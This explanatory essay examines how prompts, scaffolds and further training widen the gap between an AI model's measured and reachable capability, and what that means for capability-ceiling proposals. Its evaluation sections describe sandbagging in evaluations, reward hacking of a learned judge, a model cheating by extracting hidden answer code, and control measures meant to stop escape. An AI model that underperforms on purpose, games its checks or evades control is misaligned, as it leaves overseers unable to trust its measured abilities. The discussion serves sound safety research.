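# Elicitation gaps and the safety margin of an AI capability ceiling

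## What is an elicitation gap, and why does it matter for a capability ceiling?

An elicitation gap is the difference between the score an AI model got on a test and the score it could get if people did more to draw out its abilities. This work, called elicitation, includes rewriting the model's instructions, connecting it to tools such as a web browser, and training it further on the kind of task in the test. Developers use test scores to decide what they can safely do with a model, so a large gap can make a dangerous model look harmless.

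The gap matters for proposals to set a capability ceiling, a level of ability above which nobody may build or use an AI model. Some authors would hold AI at roughly human level while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Regulators would clear a model by testing it. If somebody later finds a way to get more out of the cleared model, it can exceed the ceiling without anyone training a new one.

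### How a test score comes about

Developers make a large language model in stages. The first training run adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing and code. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can also add skills. The last piece is a scaffold, or harness, an ordinary program around the model that gives it a task, runs the commands it writes, feeds back the results, stores its notes and calls it again until the task is done or the budget runs out.

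A test score depends on the whole setup as well as the model. An example protocol from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, shows how many choices affect the score. Evaluators first improve the prompts, the scaffold and the fine-tuning (further training for a narrow purpose) on a set of practice tasks. They then run the model on separate test tasks, so that tricks that work only on the practice set don't raise the score. Each run has a budget of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, which determine its running cost. METR sets that budget to at least twice the cost of a person's labour on the same task. A model that runs out of tokens partway through fails a task it might have finished. According to METR, results also vary widely between runs with the same prompt and scaffold, even at the setting that should make a model's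 output least random.

### Measured and reachable capability

Measured capability is the score a model reached in a given evaluation, with the elicitation its testers had done by then. Reachable capability is the score the same model could reach with a stated amount of further elicitation, by stated people, within a stated time. The elicitation gap is the second quantity minus the first:

G = R − M

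where M is measured capability and R is reachable capability. If C is the ceiling, a clearance holds only as long as M + G stays at or below C.

Suppose regulators set the ceiling at 60% on a test of difficult tasks. Evaluators measure a new model at 50%, and the regulators clear it with a ten-point margin. Eight months later, a programmer writes a scaffold that makes the model keep notes and check its own work, and the same weights score 65%. For anyone who had the model and could build such a scaffold within eight months, the elicitation gap at clearance was therefore 15 points, five more than the margin.

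Statistical error is separate from the elicitation gap. If the test had 100 independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval would extend about ten points on either side of the 50% score, and 400 tasks would cut that to about five. METR asks evaluators who need to show that a model lies below a threshold to keep repeating runs until the whole interval lies below it, or else to treat the model as above it. More runs measure the model's performance more precisely, but they don't narrow the elicitation gap because they repeat the same prompt, tools and budget. A model that fails a task under those conditions might succeed under others, so measured capability is only a lower bound on reachable capability, and clearing a model requires an upper bound.

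Reachable capability depends on who does the work, what access they have, and how much time they have. A customer who can only send text to the model through a website may add little to the developer's own result in a month, while the developer's engineers, who hold the weights and can retrain the model, may add far more in a year. Once the weights are public, anyone can work on them indefinitely. METR's protocol uses a fairly narrow test of adequate elicitation: whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's performance. This leaves out slow or surprising improvements, so for decisions with longer consequences, METR has evaluators adjust the score for what might happen next before comparing it with a threshold. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights, for example, has to allow for the fine-tuning that others would then do.

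*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, compares the labour and skill of testers with those of adversaries. Testers can stand in for an adversary if they are at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. But no team a developer could hire would match the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods might improve radically after release. Testing can therefore set an upper bound on the capability a named group could reach with today's methods, but not on what anyone could eventually reach with public weights.

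### Where the gap comes from

The 15 points in the example could have three origins.

One source of the gap is too little effort at test time. Evaluators work to deadlines, and their software has bugs. METR lists ambiguous tasks, faulty scaffold code and broken infrastructure among the problems that can distort a result, and asks that a person read the record of every run that scored below full marks and work out why the model failed. This part of the gap already exists on the day of the test, and evaluators can shrink it with more time, more money and better engineers.

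Another reason for the gap is that a technique that would raise the score may not exist yet when evaluators test the model, so even diligent evaluators would miss it. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on testing elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models "sometimes long after initial release". According to Redwood Research, developers can either forecast how far methods will improve or keep the model on their own secure servers and repeat the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating the evaluation works only while the developer controls every copy of the model.

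The gap can also come from the model. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. Redwood Research illustrates how obvious this strategy is with a prisoner whose warden asks him to try to escape, to see how clever he is. A model can also score low without any such strategy. Its training may have left it reluctant to help with dangerous tasks, or it may imitate what a typical person would write when it could do better. Developers can remove much of this reluctance with general training in helpfulness. Targeted sandbagging is harder to remove, since a model might hold back only on the few tasks that matter most and behave normally in all the training that would otherwise correct it.

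Sandbagging is also a particular problem for a ceiling set near human level. The usual remedy is to train the model on the task until it performs as well as it can, which requires people who can recognise or demonstrate a better performance. Graders lose that ability as models come to exceed human skill. But Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week judging an action that an AI agent produced in five minutes, so the remedy may break down only with models well above human level.

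### Proposals for a ceiling

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed ceiling proposal called Plan A in *AI 2040* (July 2026). It is a scenario of what governments should do, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, the two countries then operate a "moving capabilities ceiling" and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at AIs around the level of top human geniuses, and spend roughly the next ten years using those AIs to solve alignment. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause can go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

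The level of this ceiling depends on how Plan A would keep people safe during the pause. The plan does not assume that the AIs share human goals and relies mainly on control: guarded data centres, connections too slow to carry the weights out, and other AIs and human monitors watching everything the models do. Astral Codex Ten concedes that these controls would not contain a true superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The ceiling therefore keeps models within the range the controls can handle. A model that scores below the ceiling on tests but has reachable capability above it could be too capable for them to contain.

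In Plan A, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way to let models learn on the job from small amounts of data. Safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe to use, depend in the scenario on studying a model before deployment. *AI 2040* says that if models gained new capabilities afterwards, "that would invalidate the whole approach." The two presidents bargain, and both countries ban the method. The elicitation gap produces a similar problem, because people can change a model's scaffold and training after the tests are over, and a ban on models learning during deployment would not stop them.

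Plan A also treats the people who read the results as a source of risk. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the most concerning failure as a harmful AI design that gets through all the safeguards. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critical essay, points to a scenario in the plan's appendix in which the people in charge are biased in favour of their own projects, so they judge the risks too low and accept the safety cases put before them. An uncertain elicitation gap makes this easier, since an official who wants a clearance can always choose a small estimate of the gap.

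Other proposals handle the problem more briefly. The policy essay *Keep The Future Human* would allow "general systems at human but not superhuman level" and keep full artificial general intelligence and superintelligence off limits. It calls for "enormous care" with systems that approach the threshold, which is in effect an argument for some distance from the line, but it doesn't specify how much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that prohibits dangerous research and uses verification to enforce the ban. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. Better elicitation would be one such advance.

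### Two ways to err

A regulator who has only a measured score can mistakenly clear a model whose reachable capability lies above the ceiling (a false clearance) or block one whose reachable capability lies below it (a false stop). The model in the example was a false clearance, because it was cleared at 50% and later reached 65%. Suppose another model also scored 50%, but nobody could push it past 54%. After the first case, the regulator might clear only models that score below 45%. That rule would stop both models, and stopping the second would be a false stop. Both had the same score when tested, so only information about their elicitation gaps could have separated them.

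False stops undermine a ceiling whose purpose is to make useful research possible. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that if people hand safety work over to AIs, it is safest to use ones only slightly above the minimum capability the work requires. A regulator who stops too many models may leave researchers with none above that minimum. False stops also use up the limited time available under Plan A. Astral Codex Ten notes that arms-control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, and that about 1.5% of existing chips might escape inspectors and supply a secret project, which the AI Futures Project expects would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that restraint has real drawbacks, including delaying the benefits of safe AI, but still favours building the ability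 to slow down.

Developers can usually reverse a false stop, however, because the model still exists and evaluators can test it again next month with better tools. METR recommends very cautious thresholds partly because a developer can pause, gather more information and then proceed. That argument is strongest when a pause lasts weeks, and it weakens if retesting takes years or a rival keeps building in the meantime.

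Some false clearances can be reversed, and others may do no harm. If the model has stayed on the developer's servers, the developer can notice that its capabilities have risen and withdraw it. If the regulator set the ceiling well below the point of danger, a model a few points over it may be harmless. Neither protection is dependable near human level. The AI Futures Project advises against publishing the weights of the most advanced models because anyone can remove their safeguards and a secret project could use them to build something stronger. Once others have copied the weights, no regulator can recall them. The plan's default forecast puts only two months between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence, which leaves little time to discover a mistake, agree that it is one and act.

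Carlsmith argues for restraint because people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure that the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity, and if they fail once, they may not get another chance to apply the lesson. Engineers in most fields learn their safety margins from accidents, but developers working under a capability ceiling might discover that they had underestimated the elicitation gap only after a model had escaped.

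## How much can further training raise a model that has already been tested?

Further training has raised the scores of already tested models by a few percentage points in some cases and more than forty in others. The gain depended mostly on whether the trainers had a method that earlier training had left out. The clearest evidence comes from models that share a base (the weights that the first large training run produced), because any difference between their scores comes from what people did afterwards.

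### METR's study of GPT-4

METR published an early measurement of this kind in 2024. It compared the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the version OpenAI first released and with an update from June 2023. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, because it probably had a different base model.

The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families. Some tasks involved repairing a broken server, building a small web service or solving a beginner's hacking challenge. Others involved answering difficult science questions or making rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning carried about 60% of the weight, which METR considered too much. METR had used none of the tasks while developing its scaffolds. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need, and scores had levelled off by that point.

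With the same simple scaffold, the base model solved 5% of the tasks (±2) and the June version solved 30% (±6). METR reports a gain of 26 points from OpenAI's post-training (the published scores differ by 25 because they are rounded). This is about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, the previous generation, with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

METR then tried its own improvements on the June version. It switched to OpenAI's chat format with built-in tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. Finally, it trained a second model, called a reward model, on 8,947 human ratings to rate possible actions. The agent generated eight possible actions at every step and took the highest-rated one. Together, these changes raised the score by 8 points to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds,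 AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold can also lower a measured score.

A gain that is not statistically significant may still be large. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for METR's gain of about zero to 16 points, and anyone setting a safety margin would have to plan for the upper end.

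METR gave reasons why its figures might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty would separate these particular agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. Both choices could exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% may understate what that model could do, although better prompting would itself have been elicitation.

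METR also gave reasons why further training might help more than its results suggested. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had probably done less to improve those, so they might have more room to improve. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which accepted example answers but didn't offer reinforcement learning. Full access to the weights might have given much better results. METR also skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the model on records of people doing the tasks.

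METR tentatively concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it, and that dramatic further gains seem hard to get once this has been done competently. It still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

### Reinforcement learning on the same base

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a serious counterexample to the second lesson. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after conventional post-training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning. The company built R1 on the same base model, V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

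In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes an experiment that came first, a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek skipped the example answers and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base, using mathematics, programming and logic questions whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The program gave each answer a reward for being correct and for putting its reasoning in the required place. Training then computed an advantage for each answer:

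Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and consider only the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves such problems sometimes.

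At the start of further training, DeepSeek's V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. After 10,400 updates it scored 77.9%, although nobody had shown it a worked example of reasoning. Its answers became much longer and contained more checking and backtracking, and words such as "verify" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often. Both the score and the typical answer length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, around update 8,200.

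For a regulator, V3 is a better starting point than the raw base, because it was a finished product that somebody might have tested and cleared. DeepSeek's percentages for V3, R1-Zero and the final R1 were:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
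| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

An evaluator who tested V3 in December 2024 would have measured 39.2% on AIME. A month later, more training on the same base had produced a model that scored 41 points higher. The 36-point rise on CNMO is harder to explain by memorised answers, because the base's training text ended in July 2024, before that competition. DeepSeek also took its mathematics questions for reinforcement learning from competitions held before 2023.

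Other scores changed much less. Software repair rose by seven points and general knowledge by two, and R1 followed format instructions slightly less well than V3. DeepSeek attributes the small software gain to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because running a project's tests to check each answer is slow.

R1-Zero also beat the final R1 on CNMO and GPQA. DeepSeek had given up some of that performance to make R1 readable and stop it from mixing languages, so a test of the released R1 would have missed capability the company already had. During R1's development, four successive checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) scored 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8% on AIME.

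DeepSeek estimated that the computing for all this cost $294,000, or 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours. The two training runs together took less than 12 days on 512 chips. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, so the reasoning training cost roughly 5% as much. The $294,000 excludes salaries and the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

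### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

A few chip-hours of training can produce a large gain if someone else has already built a strong reasoning model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through ordinary post-training. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then chose 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied and free of formatting faults. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about seven chip-hours.

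The score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, it rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, and on GPQA Diamond from 49.0% to 56.6%. The researchers then added a technique they call budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, their software replaced the ending with the word "Wait", and the model carried on, often correcting a mistake. This raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of only two correct answers on a 30-problem test. The benefit levelled off after about six interventions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

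Muennighoff and colleagues also ran the original Qwen model, without new training, 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer. It still scored lower than the fine-tuned model. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave much worse results than training on the selected thousand, while training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the selected thousand. Only 53.6% of the selected examples had correct answers. The examples seem to have changed how the model worked through a problem more than what it knew.

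According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the result means that reasoning ability was latent in the pre-trained weights. The very small amount of training fits that explanation, but the examples came from a stronger model, which scored 60.0% on AIME in the researchers' own test, and some of the fine-tuned model's score may come from learning from that model. A later version partly supports this second explanation. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the team replaced Gemini's reasoning with text from DeepSeek-R1, and Muennighoff and colleagues call the resulting model better. The publication of R1 had raised the level of capability that Qwen models already in circulation could reach.

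### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Outside evaluators sometimes receive a model before its developer has finished it. METR got an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment. AISI later tested the newer checkpoint, which completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts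 and the second in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) concludes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of frontier capability.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the newer one was better at "The Last Ones". Fisher's exact test shows why. There were nine successes in the 20 attempts, and the test asks how often chance alone would divide them between the two checkpoints at least as unevenly as three and six. The probability of exactly that split, with three for the first checkpoint, is

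C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960 ≈ 0.15

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities of all the splits that are no more likely than this one gives p ≈ 0.37. Two equally capable checkpoints would differ this much more than a third of the time.

The second simulation, "Cooling Tower", adds some evidence. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at it, the comparison is 0 of 10 against 3 of 10 (p ≈ 0.21). Pooling the two simulations gives 3 of 20 against 9 of 20 (p ≈ 0.08), but assumes that they are equally hard. For "The Last Ones" alone, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 60. AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

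Neither Anthropic nor AISI has said how much or what kind of training separates the two checkpoints, so the gain cannot be tied to a quantity of extra work. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between an "early" version, from an internal checkpoint, and a stronger "April" version that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. Epoch AI identifies AISI's newer checkpoint with the April version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, and outside testers received an early snapshot. It describes the training after the first run only as "substantial post-training and fine-tuning".

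Epoch AI's comparison uses more data than AISI's twenty attempts. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the April version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead (one to five). The two intervals overlap, but together with AISI's results, they make it likely that the April version is a real improvement over the early one. If Epoch AI has matched the versions correctly, AISI's first published result was for a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners received.

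### When more training makes a new model

In DeepSeek's view, V3-Base already had the potential for R1's reasoning, which would make R1 a case of elicitation. DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models hold "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that releasing it takes difficult questions, a reliable way of checking answers, and enough computing power. The company's account of V3-Base's training text supports this. The text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model write plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could sort and strengthen.

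During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait", used as a cue to reconsider, hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after update 8,000. Accuracy on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics set rose from about 55% to 90%. If an ability appears only after thousands of updates, calling it latent may mean little more than that the base model could be trained to have it. A regulator could not use that definition, because nobody knows which abilities are latent until somebody has done the training.

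Compute looks like a more practical dividing line. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques that mostly had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, meaning that each matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. R1's roughly 5% was well above that, and a developer could use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the first training run. If a clearance covered everything built on an unchanged base, it could then cover a new model that got half its training compute after the test.

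A limit on compute has a loophole, however, because skills can move between models as text. A 1% limit would treat R1 as a new model but the seven-chip-hour Qwen model as elicitation, even though the Qwen model's AIME score had nearly doubled. The limit would not count the compute Google had used to build the model that wrote the reasoning examples, which was the expensive part. DeepSeek did something similar within one company. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, reports that in the fourth of R1's five training stages, DeepSeek went back to the untouched base and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples, written by an earlier checkpoint, and 200,000 others. A developer could likewise run compute-heavy experiments on a second copy of a cleared model, then transfer the results to the cleared copy with a short round of fine-tuning. Counting only the compute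 spent on the cleared copy would miss most of the total.

It may be better to state a training budget than to define exactly what counts as elicitation. A clearance could specify an amount of training, including the training of any model that supplied the examples, and treat gains within that amount as part of the elicitation gap. A model trained beyond that amount would count as new and need its own test. For a team with 147,000 chip-hours and DeepSeek's method, V3 had a gap of about 41 points on AIME.

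Knowing the method mattered as much as having the chips. OpenAI had shown a strong reasoning model, o1, before R1 appeared, but had not published its training method. Because V3 was an open model, a team that knew such a method could have improved it at once, while others with as many chips would first have had to work the method out.

### Whether much is left after competent post-training

METR's result is the main support for the view that competent post-training leaves little more capability to elicit. Some later evidence agrees. DeepSeek's last stage of reinforcement learning added less than two points on AIME, because earlier stages had already trained reasoning heavily. Muennighoff and colleagues gained little from training on 59 times as many examples, and budget forcing soon stopped helping. In all these cases, researchers were applying more of a method that had already produced most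 of its benefit.

V3 fits the opposite view. Its post-training was competent by the standards of December 2024, but a different method later doubled its score on one test and left others almost unchanged. A margin of 8 points, taken from METR's study, would have covered the later rise in software repair and about a fifth of the rise on AIME. METR's conclusion applied only to fine-tuning for agency, and its researchers did not have the weights of the model they tested and could not run reinforcement learning on it.

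Both sides can accept all these results, since gains shrink as people repeat a method and can return when someone finds a new one. They still disagree about how often new methods will come, and reinforcement learning on reasoning is only one example, which is not enough to establish a rate. The second view is still the safer basis for clearing a model, because the harm from a mistaken clearance falls on whoever assumed that no new methods would be found.

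DeepSeek's work suggests that scores are most likely to jump on tasks where each answer can be checked quickly and reliably, because its training method depends on such checks. When the company used a trained model as the judge instead of fixed rules, the judge's scores went up while performance in programming contests went down, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the judge. Among dangerous abilities, breaking into computers is easy to check because in a capture-the-flag exercise the model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. Checking whether a newly designed pathogen works requires laboratory tests that can last weeks, which should slow this kind of training considerably.

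Further training could still improve software repair, where the gain was small. DeepSeek attributed the small gain to slow checking, which it planned to speed up for the next version. An evaluator who took the seven-point gain as the most that training could add would have mistaken work that DeepSeek had not yet done for a limit of the model.

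## How much can better prompts, tools and scaffolds add?

Anyone who can send requests to a model can change its prompts, tools and scaffold without changing its weights. The gains that researchers reported in 2026 range from nothing detectable to more than 80 percentage points. Replacing one competent scaffold with another added little, but letting a model save and search its earlier work added far more on tests that require remembering what happened many steps ago.

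### How a scaffold works

Scaffolds differ in how much happens before each action. METR does most of its measurements with ReAct, a very simple scaffold, and Triframe, a more elaborate one.

The ReAct scaffold repeats a single loop. For example, to repair a program that fails its tests, the scaffold sends the model the task and a list of commands it may use, and the model replies with a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs the command, adds the error message to the text, and sends everything back. The model then replies with an edit to a file, and the loop continues.

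The Triframe scaffold adds deliberation before every action. An advisor, which is a separate model call, suggests a strategy. Several actors each propose an action in parallel. One might propose reading the error log and another rewriting the faulty function. Several raters then compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. This takes many more model calls per step, but makes the scaffold less likely to carry out a bad action.

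AI companies also sell scaffolds. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is a loop that can also start other agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list. Each company has optimised its product for its own models.

### METR's comparison of February 2026

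People had often asked METR whether its plain scaffolds made models look weaker than they were. In February 2026, it published a comparison based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR already had results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe, and it reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

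The measured difference between two scaffolds depends partly on which tasks are in the test. Bootstrapping estimates how much. If the test has 100 tasks, a computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear two or three times and about 37 don't appear at all. It recalculates both time horizons from the new list, then repeats this many times. A clearly better scaffold should have the longer time horizon in nearly every sample.

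Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favoured Triframe but was not statistically significant. These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold wins, not by how much, and a moderate gain could have gone undetected.

METR also checked whether the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens. It had allowed Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 sixteen million. The results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at eight million, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

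Products that people like to use might do no better in a test, because their users can step in when something goes wrong, whereas METR's tasks have no human in the loop. In the run records, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work for a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task it could query a function only a limited number of times, and in several runs it used most of its queries in a script that never printed the answers.

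METR acknowledged that its versions of the commercial scaffolds had rough edges, and that extra prompting against giving up early might help moderately. It had also not tested GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might use the Codex scaffold much better, though it doubted that using that model would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still be a large error for a regulator, equal to four to seven months of ordinary progress by METR's trend lines.

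When METR (2026) moved its evaluations to different software and revised its task set, it remeasured 14 models, and the new time horizons generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold and less than one hour with OpenAI's Codex. The two runs did not use exactly the same tasks, but an evaluator using only Codex would probably have estimated a time horizon well under half as long as METR did with its own scaffold.

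Prompts can also change a score by changing how a model approaches a task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, a figure too large to take literally. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats. This matters for a capability ceiling because breaking into protected files is itself an ability that a regulator may want to limit.

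### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 produced a very different result. It is a set of small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has a few possible moves, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player took:

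S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the model's number of actions. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and a level it doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels carry more weight.

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published results for the model with two harnesses. The games came from a semi-private set, which the foundation does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these percentages for each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

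| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The widely reported figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best result in each column and come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. ARC Prize bases its scores on single runs, so small differences within a column mean little. The better result cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times faster on the combinations of game and setting that both harnesses solved.

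The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, though the tester cannot read it. A step called compaction condenses long conversations, and the model continues from the condensed version. Neither harness includes instructions for the games, and by default the foundation gives models no extra tools such as code execution.

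OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. At the time, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One board takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 past boards in games that can last hundreds of actions. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

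OpenAI had an interest in showing that the harness caused the low scores, but ARC Prize later measured a gain for Astra too. Neither organisation published separate scores for the two features. Astra gained more than 60 points even with reasoning set to none (bottom row of the table), when it should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of the conversation history may therefore account for much of the gain.

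### Whether the higher score belongs to the model

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9% score, while OpenAI sells a model. It also notes that the adapter uses documented features any developer can call. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. Both accounts can be true, because any OpenAI customer can turn on the features for Astra, but a competitor can't run its own model through them.

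ARC Prize uses the two scores for different purposes. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the Standard harness.

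A capability ceiling should be judged against the 99.9% score. The adapter stores the model's own work and returns it, and has no knowledge of the games, so the skill in playing them comes from the model. Even if the software deserves some credit, the result counts as reachable capability because customers could use the same features. If a regulator had set a ceiling of 80% on this test with a margin of 15 points, Astra would have passed with 62.7% on the Standard harness, but exceeded the ceiling the same day with 99.9% on the adapter, without any new technique.

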